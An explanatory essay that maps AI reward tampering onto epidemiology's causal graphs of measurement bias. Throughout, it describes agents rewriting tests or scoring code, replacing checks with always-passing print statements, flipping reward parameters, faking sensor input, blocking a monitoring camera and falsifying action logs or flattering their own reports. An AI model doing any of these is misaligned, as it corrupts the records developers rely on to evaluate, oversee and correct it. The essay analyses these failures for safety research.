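# Reward tampering as measurement bias: what causal graphs from epidemiology say about corrupted feedback

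## What are reward tampering and measurement bias?

Reward tampering, a term from AI safety, is interference by an artificial agent with the process that scores its work. Measurement bias is a term from epidemiology, the study of the causes and spread of disease in populations. It means distortion in a study's conclusions caused by recording variables wrongly. Both involve a record that stands in for an outcome people care about. Epidemiologists have worked on faulty records since at least the 1950s, and they now classify the faults with causal graphs, which are diagrams of what affects what. The same graphs can describe an agent and its reward, although an agent differs in important ways from the drugs that epidemiologists study.

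### Intended and observed reward

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error. It observes the state of its surroundings, acts, and receives a number called the reward. Training adjusts the agent's policy, the rule it uses to choose actions, so that its later actions earn more reward.

The standard theory assumes that a designer can assign rewards so that collecting the most reward amounts to doing the task. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) question this assumption in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*. They distinguish the intended reward, which would encourage the task the designers have in mind, from the observed reward, which is the number the agent receives. A reward process produces the observed reward. This process typically includes a way of collecting data about the world, a function that turns the data into a number, and perhaps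 a channel through which users can update that function.

Reward tampering happens when an agent improperly influences the process that produces its reward, which weakens or breaks the link between the observed reward and the intended task. For example, suppose the operator of a social media feed wants it to serve useful content and scores it by the number of "likes". The feed can get more likes by finding better posts. It could also get them by manipulating users' emotions so that they press the button more readily, which raises the count without making the content more useful. Everitt and colleagues take this example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. The claim that real feeds do this is a hypothesis.

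An agent can tamper with its reward in two ways. In reward function tampering, the agent changes the function that computes its reward, or the feedback that trains that function. In input tampering, it distorts the information the function receives, as a cleaning robot would if it covered its own dirt sensor.

In the 2021 version of their paper, they judged that existing agents mostly lacked the capability for serious tampering, but that has changed. The evaluation group METR reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that leading models, given software and AI research tasks, tried to raise their scores by modifying the tests or the scoring code, and often succeeded. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) reproduces the behaviour deliberately by giving a language model write access to the environment that evaluates its code. During training, the model replaced the real checks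 in the test function with print statements that always pass. The paper notes that production systems do not typically grant such access.

Reward tampering is narrower than reward hacking, the usual name for getting unintended reward by any means. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), from the AI risk research institute MIRI, describes agents that hard-code answers to the automated tests of their work and agents that attack the tests themselves. Both kinds of agent get reward for work they haven't done, but only attacking the tests is tampering as Everitt and colleagues define it. Their definition excludes gaming a reward function that runs as its designers built it.

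### How a bad record misleads a study

The standard textbook *Causal Inference* (Hernán and Robins, 2020) introduces measurement bias with a street experiment. An investigator looks up at the sky at random moments to see whether other pedestrians look up too. Her collaborator, who keeps the records, misses half of the people who do.

Suppose that 60% of pedestrians look up when she does and 20% when she does not. If her collaborator catches only half of those who look up, he will record 30% and 10%, so the measured effect will be 20 percentage points instead of 40. The study understates the effect but gets its direction right. Now suppose he knows what she hopes to find and watches more closely while she is looking up, so that he catches everyone then and half of them otherwise. He will record 60% and 10%, an effect of 50 points, which is too large. Worse, if her looking up had no effect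 and 20% looked up either way, he would record 20% and 10%, a 10-point effect that does not exist.

Randomisation makes the two sets of moments comparable, but it does not prevent bias in how the collaborator fills in the sheet. In the bad case, unlike the harmless-looking one, the treatment itself influences the recording, and a causal graph can show this difference.

### Causal graphs

A causal graph has a node for each variable and an arrow for each direct causal influence, and the arrows never form a loop. Leaving out an arrow is a strong assumption because it rules out a direct effect, while including one only allows for an effect. A path is a route between two nodes that follows arrows in either direction and visits no node twice. Hernán and Robins compare paths to pipes through which association flows. Whether it flows depends on the nodes in between, and three examples from their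 book cover the possibilities.

Aspirin reduces the clumping of blood platelets, which lowers the risk of heart disease. The causal graph is aspirin → platelet clumping → heart disease. This path is open, so aspirin users and non-users have different rates of heart disease. The difference disappears if investigators look only at people with low clumping, because in this graph aspirin affects heart disease only through clumping. Once we know a person's level of clumping, knowing whether they took aspirin doesn't help us predict heart disease. Statisticians call restricting the analysis to one level of a variable conditioning, and conditioning on the middle variable in a chain blocks the path.

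People who carry lighters get more lung cancer, but lighters do not cause it. Smoking causes both: lighter ← smoking → lung cancer. This open path through a common cause creates an association without a causal effect, which is called confounding. Conditioning on smoking, for instance by studying only nonsmokers, blocks the path.

The third case is a collider, a variable where two arrowheads meet, which blocks its path unless we condition on it. Suppose a genetic variant and smoking each raise the risk of heart disease, and neither affects the other (variant → heart disease ← smoking). The variant doesn't predict smoking in the general population, but it does among heart patients. A patient without the variant probably fell ill for some other reason, possibly smoking, so smokers are more common among the patients who lack the variant than among those who have it. Looking only at heart patients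 conditions on the collider and opens the path. Conditioning on a consequence of the collider, such as a drug that doctors prescribe after the diagnosis, also opens it.

Hernán and Robins use "confounding" only for bias from common causes, and call bias from conditioning on a common effect "selection bias". Bulbulia (2024), in *Methods in causal inference. Part 3*, counts both as confounding. The distinction is useful when studying agents because developers who filter feedback before training on it run into selection bias in particular.

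These examples follow a general rule called d-separation. A path is blocked if it contains a non-collider that the analysis conditions on, or a collider when the analysis conditions on neither the collider nor anything it affects. Otherwise, the path is open. Two variables are independent if every path between them is blocked. An open path means they may be associated, but the graph doesn't show how strongly.

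### The true variable, its record and its error

Ordinary causal graphs assume perfect measurement. *Causal Diagrams and Measurement Bias* (Hernán and Cole, 2009) drops this assumption by using separate nodes for each variable and its recorded value. Its example is a study of whether statins, which are cholesterol-lowering drugs, damage the liver.

Let A be a patient's true statin use. The researchers do not see A. They see A*, an entry that someone has copied out of the medical records. The copyist may slip, the doctor may have forgotten to note the prescription, or the patient may have left the pills in the drawer. So A* has an arrow from A and a second arrow from a node U_A, which stands for everything other than A that determines A*. The outcome gets the same treatment: Y is true liver toxicity, Y* is the recorded version, and U_Y is the error node that collects the other influences on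 Y*. In the simplest case the whole graph is

U_A → A* ← A → Y → Y* ← U_Y.

The researchers want the arrow from A to Y. All they have is the association between the two starred nodes at the edges.

Hernán and Cole classify measurement errors by two properties. The errors U_A and U_Y are independent if they are unrelated, and dependent if they are related, for example through a shared cause. They are nondifferential if neither variable's true value affects the error in measuring the other, and differential if at least one does.

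| Type of error | What the graph contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Independent, nondifferential | No link between the error nodes and no arrow from a true variable to the other's error | Haphazard slips in entering drug use and liver results into electronic records |
| Dependent, nondifferential | A common cause of U_A and U_Y | A phone interview in which a person's memory affects the answers about both drug and liver |
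| Independent, differential | An arrow from A to U_Y, or from Y to U_A | Doctors who suspect statins watch statin patients' livers more closely; or, with dementia as the outcome, the disease spoils the recall of drug use |
| Dependent, differential | Both features at once | An interview that depends on memory, in a study where the disease also impairs memory |

If statins had no effect on the liver, the graph would have no arrow from A to Y. With independent, nondifferential errors, it would then fall into two separate pieces, so A* and Y* would be independent and the study would correctly find no effect. A shared memory problem opens a path from A* back to the common cause and forward to Y*. Closer monitoring opens the path A* ← A → U_Y → Y*. By the path rules, statins would appear to affect the liver in both of these cases.

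According to Hernán and Cole, measurement error generally biases results, except when there is no true effect and the error is independent and nondifferential. The 2026 guide *Roadmap for systematic identification and analysis of multiple biases in causal inference* gives the same rule. This rule is a little too strict for some outcomes. If the outcome is continuous and the error is pure noise around the true value, the estimated average difference between two groups is unbiased, though less precise, even when there is a real effect.

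Nab, Groenwold and colleagues (2019), in *Measurement error in continuous endpoints in randomised trials*, show this by simulation. They started from a real trial in which iron supplements in pregnancy raised haemoglobin, the oxygen-carrying protein in blood, by 6.9 grams per litre. Taking that figure as the true effect, they generated 50,000 small trials and added several kinds of error to the blood measurements. Random noise left the average estimate at about 6.9. An instrument that read 5% too high in both groups raised it only to 7.2. When only the iron group's readings were 5% too high, the estimate rose to 13.3, because 5% of a haemoglobin level near 127 is more than 6 grams per litre, about as much as the iron itself added. With that error, 48% of trials of a supplement that did nothing would have shown a statistically significant effect, compared with the 5% that the test is supposed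 to allow.

### From patients to policies

The same graph can describe reinforcement learning. The exposure A is the agent's action or its whole policy. The true outcome Y is the intended reward, for example whether a program really works, and the measured outcome Y* is the observed reward. The error node U_Y represents everything else that affects the observed reward, such as a rater's mood, a bug in a test or the contents of the scoring file. Comparing two versions of an agent corresponds to a trial with two arms. The star in Y* marks the observed reward, but Everitt and colleagues use a star for the intended reward.

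The medical graph's error in measuring A mostly disappears for agents. Developers know which version of an agent they ran, and logs record what it did, so A* equals A and there is no U_A. Dependent errors can still occur when there are two records of the same outcome, such as verdicts from two judges, which are models or programs that decide whether the agent's output succeeded. VanderWeele's lecture slides *Measurement Error* (2023) define the errors in two measurements as independent when the measurements are independent given the true values, so two judges with the same blind spot have dependent errors.

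The main question that remains is whether the error in Y* is differential. VanderWeele and Li (2018), in *Simple Sensitivity Analysis for Differential Measurement Error*, define it through conditional probabilities. Leaving out background variables for the moment, the error is nondifferential with respect to A when

P(Y* | A, Y) = P(Y* | Y).

In words, once we know whether the task was really done, knowing which policy did it doesn't further help predict the score. If A affects Y* by a route that does not pass through Y, as when an agent rewrites its own tests, the error is differential.

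Hernán and Robins instead define the error as the difference Y* − Y and call it nondifferential when its distribution does not depend on A. This definition does not work for a success-or-failure outcome when A affects Y, as a policy worth training normally would.

A judge's error can be nondifferential and still change two versions' scores by different amounts. Suppose a judge passes 90% of real successes and wrongly passes 20% of real failures, whichever version of the agent it is scoring. The old version succeeds on 40 tasks out of 100, so the judge misses 4 successes and passes 12 of the 60 failures, which adds 8 points to the score. The new version succeeds on 70, so the judge misses 7 successes and passes 6 of the 30 failures, which takes 1 point off. The distribution of errors depends on the version only because the two versions have different numbers of successes and failures. The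 conditional definition compares successes with successes and failures with failures, so it correctly classes this judge's error as nondifferential.

The conditional form also has a problem, because conditioning on the true outcome can make the judge's error depend on the policy even when no arrow runs from the policy to the error node. Suppose half the tasks are easy and half are hard, and the judge recognises 95% of correct solutions to easy tasks but 60% of correct solutions to hard ones. The old and new versions of the policy both solve 80% of the easy tasks, but the old one solves 20% of the hard tasks and the new one 60%. The judge then recognises 88% of the old version's successes and only 80% of the new version's, because a larger share of the new version's successes are on hard tasks. Difficulty affects both the true outcome and the judge's error, so Y is a collider on the path from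 A through Y and difficulty to Y*, and conditioning on Y opens that path. Conditioning on the task as well closes it. VanderWeele and Li allow for this by stating their definition within levels of measured background variables.

*Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) makes the same distinction for AI judges. It calls a judge conditionally non-differential if, for each task and true result, every version's attempts have the same chance of passing, and marginally non-differential if the overall rates are equal across versions. Neither property implies the other. The overall rates determine whether a comparison of total scores is correct. The conditional property helps distinguish a change in which tasks get solved from a judge's response to something else about the agent.

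Part of this translation has already been published. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) states that the classical algebra for misclassification that differs between groups of patients also holds when the groups are different prompts given to a language model. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) separates judges that are equally accurate on both arms of a comparison from judges whose accuracy depends on the arm, which is the distinction between nondifferential and differential error under other names. Both papers deal with judges that make mistakes, not with agents that interfere with the judges. Everitt and colleagues use causal diagrams to analyze interference, but their classes of tampering differ from the epidemiologists' classes of error.

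No established theory connects reward tampering to measurement bias. We infer from comparing the two literatures that an agent which edits its tests creates differential error, through an arrow from A to U_Y. The inference is fairly safe for the shape of the graph, but the comparison is weaker on what produces the arrow. If a statin distorts a liver test, doctors don't prescribe it more often as a result, whereas training strengthens any action that raises the observed reward, including actions that raise it by corrupting the record.

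## How does reward tampering look in a causal graph?

Everitt and colleagues analyse reward tampering with causal influence diagrams, which are causal graphs that also mark what an agent decides and what it tries to maximise. Epidemiologists can leave out these marks because a statin has no goal that distorting a liver test would serve, but an agent may gain a lot by distorting its reward. The diagrams let us trace how an action might raise the observed reward, and check whether it does so by doing the task or by bypassing it.

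### Decisions, rewards and instrumental goals

Influence diagrams come from decision analysis, where they help people make better choices. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) instead uses them to predict the choices of a system that maximises a given objective.

The diagrams have three kinds of node. A decision node is a choice the agent makes. A utility node is a quantity the agent tries to maximise, and if there are several, the agent tries to maximise their expected sum. Chance nodes represent everything else. An arrow into a chance node or a utility node means causal influence, as in an ordinary causal graph. Arrows into a decision node, called information links, show what the agent can observe when it chooses. The diagram doesn't specify how the agent decides. The agent chooses a policy for that, which can use only the information the links provide.

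Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, give the example of a program that recommends how many calories a person should eat. Its utility is the person's fitness, which depends on the recommendation and on how active the person is. The program cannot observe the activity itself, only a step count from a fitness tracker. The diagram therefore contains the path

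physical activity → step count → recommendation → fitness

and a separate arrow from physical activity straight to fitness. The arrow from the step count to the recommendation is an information link.

Everitt and colleagues define an agent as having an instrumental goal to cause an event if it can cause the event and the event increases its observed reward. Influencing a variable X can therefore be an instrumental goal only if X lies on a directed path in the graph from a decision to a reward, meaning a path whose arrows all point forward. In the fitness example, no directed path leads from the recommendation to physical activity, so changing the person's activity cannot be an instrumental goal for the program.

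The 2019 paper would still have counted an incentive to change the activity, because activity affects fitness. Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020) objected in *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* that the older definition includes events an agent cannot bring about, and so overstates the incentives that shape its policy. The path must therefore now start at the agent's own decision.

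*Agent Incentives* turns the rule into a theorem. An agent has an instrumental control incentive on X if, under every optimal policy, choosing how its decision affects X would change its expected utility, even with the decision's other effects unchanged. The theorem states that a graph allows such an incentive exactly when a directed path runs from the decision through X to a utility node. The incentive corresponds to what the computer scientist Judea Pearl called a natural indirect effect. Epidemiologists use the same idea to study how much of a treatment's effect passes through an intermediate variable, such as platelet clumping in the case of aspirin.

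An event is an instrumental goal in this sense if causing it would help the agent achieve its objective, even if the agent has no such goal in mind. Everitt and colleagues leave open whether an agent would need to reason about causes to find such an event.

### Changing the reward function

The running example is a gridworld, a small board on which a simulated agent moves one tile at a time. The agent can push rocks and diamonds by walking into them. The designers want diamonds but no rocks in a goal area, so the intended reward at each time step is the number of diamonds there minus the number of rocks there.

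In the version with a changeable reward function, the function itself is part of the board. Two tiles hold its parameters, one for diamonds and one for rocks, and each parameter is either +1 or −1. The observed reward at each step is

R = Θ_diamond × (diamonds in the goal area) + Θ_rock × (rocks in the goal area).

When the agent stands on a parameter tile, the sign of that parameter flips. Another tile represents the user, who sets the parameters to their intended values, +1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks, whenever the agent visits. The parameters start out reversed, so the function rewards rocks. The designers expect the agent to pass the user on its way and the user to correct this mistake.

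Call the agent's first action A₁, the next state of the board S₂, the parameters at that time Θ₂ᴿ, and the reward R₂. The designers hope the agent will earn its reward along the path A₁ → S₂ → R₂, by moving diamonds. But the action can also affect the parameters, which gives a second path:

A₁ → Θ₂ᴿ → R₂.

The parameters lie on a directed path from a decision to a reward, so influencing them may be an instrumental goal, and in this gridworld it is. A standard agent, which maximises the sum of its observed rewards, does best by setting both parameters to +1 and then collecting rocks as well as diamonds. With one diamond and one rock in the goal area, it receives 1 + 1 = 2 at every step, while the intended reward is 1 − 1 = 0. If it had visited the user and delivered only the diamond, the observed and intended rewards would both have been 1.

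The formal definition of reward function tampering depends on conditions that the user assumes will hold. The user hopes that under these conditions the implemented reward function will match the intended one, at least eventually. The agent tampers if it influences the implemented function by making one of the conditions fail. Here the conditions are that the agent does not walk around the user and does not visit the parameter tiles.

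An agent that avoids the user therefore tampers even though it leaves the reward function unchanged, because it keeps a faulty function from being corrected, whereas an agent that visits the user changes the function without tampering. Both influences run along A₁ → Θ₂ᴿ → R₂, so we cannot tell a correction from an attack by the shape of the graph. Someone has to specify which part of the world counts as the reward function and which conditions the user relies on. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge this and point out that an ordinary description of states, actions and rewards does not contain enough information to identify tampering.

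Some versions of Super Mario contain a bug that lets a player run arbitrary code by making particular moves in the game. A capable agent could in principle use it to set the score directly, so a game board that contains its own scoring rule is less contrived than it may look.

The optimal agent is a theoretical benchmark, and a real learning algorithm might never find the parameter tiles. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) tested agents on a simplified version of the game. Each diamond in the goal area gives a reward of +1 per step and each rock gives −1, but a switch changes the observed reward for a rock to +10. The agents first trained on a board without the switch. When a standard deep learning algorithm continued training on the full board, it learned to exploit the switch and neglect the real task.

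### Changing the reward function's input

In the other version of the gridworld, the agent cannot change the reward function, but the function gets its information through a camera. The camera shows only four tiles near the agent, and the reward depends on how many diamonds appear in the camera's latest view of the goal area. The agent can add a fake diamond to one of the four visible tiles by visiting a special tile. Everitt and colleagues compare this to taping a small picture onto part of the lens. The picture stays there as the agent moves, but if the agent tries to add a fifth, all of them come off.

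Let O₂ be the observation and Θ₂ᴼ the parameter that determines how the observation depends on the board. The intended route to reward is A₁ → S₂ → O₂ → R₂, on which the agent moves a diamond and the camera records it. The tampering route is

A₁ → Θ₂ᴼ → O₂ → R₂.

An optimal standard agent visits the special tile until every tile in its view appears to contain a diamond, then walks to the goal area. It collects the highest possible observed reward without moving any real diamonds.

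A reward function relies on an assumed relationship between its observations and the features of the world that matter for the task. Some variation in this relationship is acceptable, such as when the agent turns its head and the camera turns with it. Input tampering changes the relationship beyond its intended range. The definition is restricted to features that matter for the task because a camera with a photograph in front of it still shows exactly what is in front of it. Its relationship to the world as a whole has not changed, but the relationship between the image and the positions of the diamonds has.

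Taping over the lens also makes it harder for the agent to find its way if it relies on the same camera, which can lower its later reward. The diagram shows this effect as a path from the observation through the agent's next action to a later reward, O₂ → A₂ → R₃. An agent with a separate camera would avoid this drawback, so its net incentive to tamper would be stronger. In the gridworld, the agent and the reward function share a camera, and the agent still gets more reward by tampering.

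### The same examples as measurement error

Both examples can be redrawn in the form Hernán and Cole use for mismeasured outcomes. Everitt and colleagues do not make this connection, which is an inference from the two sets of definitions. A is again the agent's action, Y is the intended reward and Y* is the observed reward. The error node U_Y includes the reward parameters in one example and the camera parameter in the other, because both affect Y* without being part of Y.

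| Measurement-error graph | Altered reward parameters | Fake diamonds on the camera |
|---|---|---|
| A, the exposure | The action A₁ | The action A₁ |
| Y, the true outcome | Diamonds minus rocks in the goal area | Real diamonds in the goal area |
| U_Y, the error node | Includes Θ₂ᴿ | Includes Θ₂ᴼ |
| Y*, the measured outcome | R₂ | R₂, computed from O₂ |
| Route through the task | A₁ → S₂ → R₂ | A₁ → S₂ → O₂ → R₂ |
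| Route through the error | A₁ → Θ₂ᴿ → R₂ | A₁ → Θ₂ᴼ → O₂ → R₂ |

If we leave out the intermediate steps, both examples have the same graph. The task gives A → Y → Y*, and tampering gives

A → U_Y → Y*.

Some arithmetic shows what the error node contains in the first example. With d diamonds and r rocks in the goal area, the intended reward is d − r, and the error in the observed reward is

Y* − Y = (Θ_diamond − 1) × d + (Θ_rock + 1) × r.

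With the user's settings, the error is zero whatever the agent delivers. With the faulty starting values, it is 2r − 2d, so delivering one diamond gives a reward of −1 instead of +1. With both parameters at +1, the error is 2r, so the altered function gives more reward than intended only when there are rocks in the goal area. For example, the intended reward is 0 both for an empty goal area and for one with a diamond and a rock, but the altered function gives 0 for the first and 2 for the second. The number of rocks therefore belongs in U_Y as well, because the true outcome is only the difference between the number of diamonds and the number of rocks.

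This also confirms that the error is differential, meaning that the observed reward depends on what the agent did even when the intended reward is the same. If an agent visits the user and then delivers one diamond and one rock, its intended and observed rewards are both 0. If it instead sets both parameters to +1 and delivers the same two objects, its intended reward is still 0 but its observed reward is 2.

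The redrawn graph no longer shows whether the agent attacked the function or its input. This distinction matters to anyone trying to repair the system, although it doesn't affect whether the record is biased. The graph also compresses time. If A stands for a whole policy over many steps, Y and Y* become totals, and U_Y has to include every later setting of the parameters. A legitimate visit to the user also has the same arrow from A to U_Y as tampering does, even though it improves the measurement.

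The arrow from Y to Y* also leaves out a step, the observation through which the true outcome normally reaches the reward, like O₂ in the camera example. This step is needed because developers cannot base feedback directly on something they do not observe. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) includes a diagram of an AI weather reporter that answers questions about sunshine, which its developers have not measured. Sunshine affects the readings they do have, such as temperature, but the diagram has no arrow from sunshine to the training reward. The diagram with changeable reward parameters makes the reward a direct function of the board, so it rules out input tampering by assumption.

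When people provide the reward, the error node partly represents the rater. Ward, Everitt and colleagues apply the path rule to human feedback. A rater has to see an agent's behaviour before judging it, so the behaviour can change the rater's mood or preferences, which affect the feedback. The rater's preferences therefore lie on a directed path from the behaviour to the reward, and influencing them may be an instrumental goal. This applies even when the rater sees only one response, although the effect is stronger over longer interactions.

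### Bias and gain

To find out whether the association between A and Y* misrepresents the effect of A on Y, an epidemiologist looks for any open path between A and Y* other than A → Y → Y*. Everitt and colleagues look only for directed paths from the agent's decision to its utility, because they want to know whether the agent could gain by causing something. In their diagrams of a standard agent, the utility node is the observed reward Y*, while the designers care about Y.

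A score can be biased even when the agent has no incentive to bias it. Suppose a company tests an old version of an agent in January with strict raters and a new version in June with lenient ones. The date affects both which version is tested and how lenient the raters are, so the graph contains the path version ← date → leniency → score, and the new version looks better than it is. But neither version can influence the date or the choice of raters. No directed path leads from the agent's decisions to the raters' leniency, so causing this bias cannot be an instrumental goal for the agent.

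An instrumental goal need not involve any bias. For example, moving a diamond to the goal area is a means of getting reward, and it lies on the directed path through the task. An instrumental goal in a diagram is a reason for concern only if the path runs through something the designers want the agent to leave alone.

Experiments can also separate the two questions. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) built a gridworld in which an agent should push one box into a hole. A camera monitors the hole and ends the episode when it detects a box going in. The agent gets a reward of 1 for each box in the hole and loses 0.01 for each step. If it first blocks the camera with a box, the episode continues and it can push both boxes in, collecting the reward twice. Agents that planned far enough ahead learned to do this. An agent that maximised only its immediate reward, plus an overseer's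 estimate of how useful each step would be later, did not. Blocking the camera would have corrupted the record equally for both kinds of agent. But the short-sighted agent's objective did not include later rewards when it chose its first moves, so there was no path from blocking the camera to its utility.

A gap between the record and the truth does not by itself show an incentive. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) gave language models a text version of a game about watering tomatoes, in which stepping into a bucket makes every tile look like a watered tomato. GPT-5-mini averaged an observed reward of 13.26 and a true score of 3.41, while Qwen3-235B-Instruct averaged 5.01 on both. GPT-5-mini's record was therefore biased, overstating its performance almost fourfold, and Çağatan and Zhao describe the results as consistent with exploiting what the reward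 function observes. But they had not trained the models on the game, and their prompts described neither its objective nor its reward, so the results do not establish that GPT-5-mini used the bucket because doing so raised its observed reward. Opryshko and colleagues provide stronger evidence on that point, because they trained agents on the observed reward in the same game and the standard agents learned to exploit it.

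Just as an open path in an epidemiological graph allows an association without guaranteeing one, a directed path from an agent's decision through X to its utility allows an instrumental control incentive on X without guaranteeing one. If there is no such path, there is no such incentive. Everitt and colleagues therefore use their diagrams only to show that an instrumental goal is absent, and say that an agent "may" have one when the path exists. They note that an agent has nothing to gain by changing a reward function that already gives the maximum reward in every state, even though the path exists.

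The length of an episode can also determine whether tampering is worthwhile. Suppose that delivering a diamond honestly takes 4 steps and earns 1 at every step after that, while flipping a parameter and delivering both a diamond and a rock takes 8 steps and then earns 2 per step. Over 10 steps, the honest route earns 6 and tampering earns 4, but over 20 steps they earn 16 and 24. The relevant paths in the graph are the same for both lengths. As *Agent Incentives* acknowledges, this kind of analysis cannot compare the strength of different incentives.

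The analysis also depends on drawing the right arrows. Developers have an advantage over epidemiologists because they build much of the system and often know what can affect what. But they can be wrong about their own software. If they leave out the arrow from an agent's actions to its test files because they believe the files are write-protected, the diagram will show no incentive to tamper with them, and that conclusion is only as reliable as the write protection.

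## Which kinds of reward tampering match which kinds of measurement error?

In the causal graphs of both gridworld attacks, an arrow runs from the agent's action to the error in its reward. Other failures of feedback have different graphs. When a tired rater clicks the wrong button, no arrow runs from the agent to the mistake. When an agent falsifies its own log, the error is in the record of its actions, and the outcome may still be recorded correctly. We can sort most of these cases by asking, as epidemiologists do, whether the agent's actions would still be associated with the observed reward if they had no effect on the true outcome.

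### The test under no true effect

The test is applied to a graph by deleting the arrow from A to Y and checking whether an open path still connects the actions to the observed reward. If one does, a useless action can look useful in the record. In the statin study, haphazard data entry left no such path, but closer monitoring of statin patients did.

The actions must have no effect on any task, which is a stronger condition than no effect on the total. Bulbulia calls it by its standard name, the sharp null hypothesis. Suppose two versions of an agent each solve 50 tasks out of 100, but the new one solves 10 hard tasks that the old one failed and fails 10 easy tasks that the old one solved. A judge passes 95% of correct solutions to easy tasks, 60% of correct solutions to hard ones, and no incorrect solutions. On average, the new version gains 6 points on the hard tasks and loses 9.5 on the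 easy ones, so its score drops by 3.5 points even though the judge treats both versions alike on every task. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* proves more generally that if a judge's errors depend only on the task and the true result, each task gained or lost counts in proportion to how well the judge tells success from failure on that task.

The same paper points out that when errors are differential, a statistical test on the judge's verdicts alone can show a difference between two versions that perform equally well. Developers could check for this by setting tasks that no agent can complete. Every pass would then be an error, and if one version passed more often than another, the errors would depend on the version. This check tests only how the judge treats failures, so it would miss a judge that passes one version's real successes more often.

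The table shows the test result for six cases. "Inferred" marks a match based on comparing definitions from the two fields, not on a published analysis.

| Case | Arrows | Example | Association under no true effect? | Status of the match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random label noise | U_Y → Y*, with nothing from A to U_Y | A rater sometimes clicks the wrong button | No | Published for AI judges |
| Altered sensor, grader or rater | A → U_Y → Y* | An agent rewrites its tests | Yes | Published for judges whose errors vary by agent; inferred for tampering |
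| One agent writes both records | A* ← U_A ← shared cause → U_Y → Y* | An agent reports both its steps and its results | Yes, for the logged actions | Inferred |
| Failed agent rewrites its log | A* ← U_A ← Y → Y* | After failing, an agent logs a check it never ran | Yes, for the logged actions | Inferred |
| Misspecified reward | A → wrong quantity → Y* | A robot dumps dirt and collects it again | Yes, if Y is what the designers wanted | Inferred |
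| Changed preferences | A → preferences → Y* | A feed changes what its user enjoys | Depends on whose preferences define Y | Inferred |

### Errors in the record of the outcome

Random label noise is independent, nondifferential error as long as mistakes on a given task are equally likely whichever policy did it. This holds even if the noise is large or doesn't average out to zero. With the judge that passes 90% of real successes and 20% of real failures, two versions that solve the same 50 tasks out of 100 each score 45 + 10 = 55 on average. Both scores are 5 points too high on average, but the noise doesn't favor either version.

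An agent that alters a sensor, a grader or a rater creates differential error. Suppose that the tests are perfect until an agent tampers with them, and that the new version of the agent rewrites them on 20 of the 50 tasks it fails. The new version scores 70 and the old version 50, although both are equally good at the work. Everitt and colleagues give hypothetical examples with the same structure. A self-driving car finds a bug in its GPS receiver that makes it appear to have arrived, and stops driving. Another agent, which receives wireless updates from its manufacturer, designs its own update to install a reward function that always gives the maximum. The car corrupts the input and the other agent corrupts the reward function, but both get more reward without making progress on the task.

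Agents with this arrow in their graphs can do very different amounts of damage. The *Roadmap for systematic identification and analysis of multiple biases in causal inference* distinguishes additive differential error, in which the exposure shifts the recorded outcome, from multiplicative differential error, in which the exposure changes how strongly the record depends on the truth. An agent that adds 10 points to all its scores produces additive error. Its better work still scores higher than its worse work, and developers who discovered the bonus could subtract it. An agent that overwrites all its scores with 100 produces an extreme multiplicative error. The scores no longer depend on the work, so no correction could recover the truth from them. A causal graph cannot show this difference because its arrows do not indicate whether one cause changes the effect of another.

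Published work already matches ordinary judge mistakes to differential error. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) concludes that a judge's error rates can depend on the trajectories it reads, which are step-by-step records of what an agent did. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* compares judge errors that change from version to version with what happens when developers optimise a policy against a fixed reward model, where the true reward eventually falls while the measured reward keeps rising. Extending the match to an agent that rewrites its grader is still an inference, but a small one, because the definition of differential error does not depend on why the error differs.

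Experiments are needed to determine whether a particular arrow exists. For example, an agent's closing message might persuade a judge that failed work succeeded, which would create a path from the agent to the judge's error. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* tested this by randomly showing or hiding the message for the same agent and task. The predicted increase in wrongly accepted work did not appear.

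### Errors in the record of the actions

Developers know which version of an agent they ran, but they may know less about a step inside a run. Suppose they want to know whether an extra check makes programs more reliable, and rely on the agent's own log to learn whether it ran the check.

If the agent also reports whether the program works, its two reports may have dependent errors. Bulbulia describes a historical version of this problem in a study of whether belief in "big Gods" made ancient societies more complex. Societies that kept better records might leave fuller evidence of both their beliefs and their social complexity. Record quality would then create an association between belief and complexity in the data, even if neither affected the other.

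Suppose the agent does the check in half of its runs, 60% of its programs work, and the check makes no difference. The agent reports truthfully in a random half of all runs. In the rest, it reports that it did the check and that the program works, whatever happened. Out of 100 runs, the records will show 75 with the check, 65 of them successful, and 25 without it, 15 of them successful. The recorded success rates are 87% and 60%, so a useless check appears to add 27 percentage points.

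The two errors are dependent because they share a cause, the agent's habit of flattering itself. They are nondifferential because the agent flatters itself at random. If it did so mainly after failures, the true outcome would affect the error in the action log, and the errors would also be differential. The classification also depends on which action the developers ask about, because writing a flattering report is also an action. If A stands for the flattery instead of the check, the graph is A → U_Y → Y*, as it is for rewritten tests, so training on these reports would reward the flattery.

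In recall bias, the outcome distorts the record of the exposure (Y → U_A → A*). Hernán and Cole give the example of a study that asks mothers, after they give birth, how much alcohol they drank during pregnancy. A birth defect may affect what a mother recalls. An agent would create the same structure if it failed a task and then edited its log to include a check it had skipped.

In 100 runs like those above, but with the outcomes recorded correctly, 40 fail, and the agent skipped the check in 20 of those. Suppose it falsely logs the check as done in 10 of those 20. The log will then show 30 successes in 60 runs with the check and 30 in 40 runs without it, so the useless check appears to reduce the success rate from 75% to 50%.

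The observed reward in this example is correct, so the agent has falsified evidence without tampering with its reward. When there is no true effect, the agent's true actions pass the test and only its logged actions fail. The false entries would become input tampering if the reward function used the log as input, as when a grader gives marks for careful procedure. Otherwise, they mainly mislead people who study the logs to learn which behaviour works or whether the agent follows instructions.

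### Disputes over how to draw the error

Epidemiologists disagree about how a causal graph should show measurement error. Hernán and Cole put all causes of the measured value except the true value into a single error node. Shahar (2009), in *Causal diagrams for encoding and evaluation of information bias*, draws those causes as separate nodes, labelled M. In one of his examples, gynaecologists examine patients more often after prescribing them replacement hormones, and the extra examinations detect more cases of endometrial cancer. The path is hormones → examinations → diagnosed cancer.

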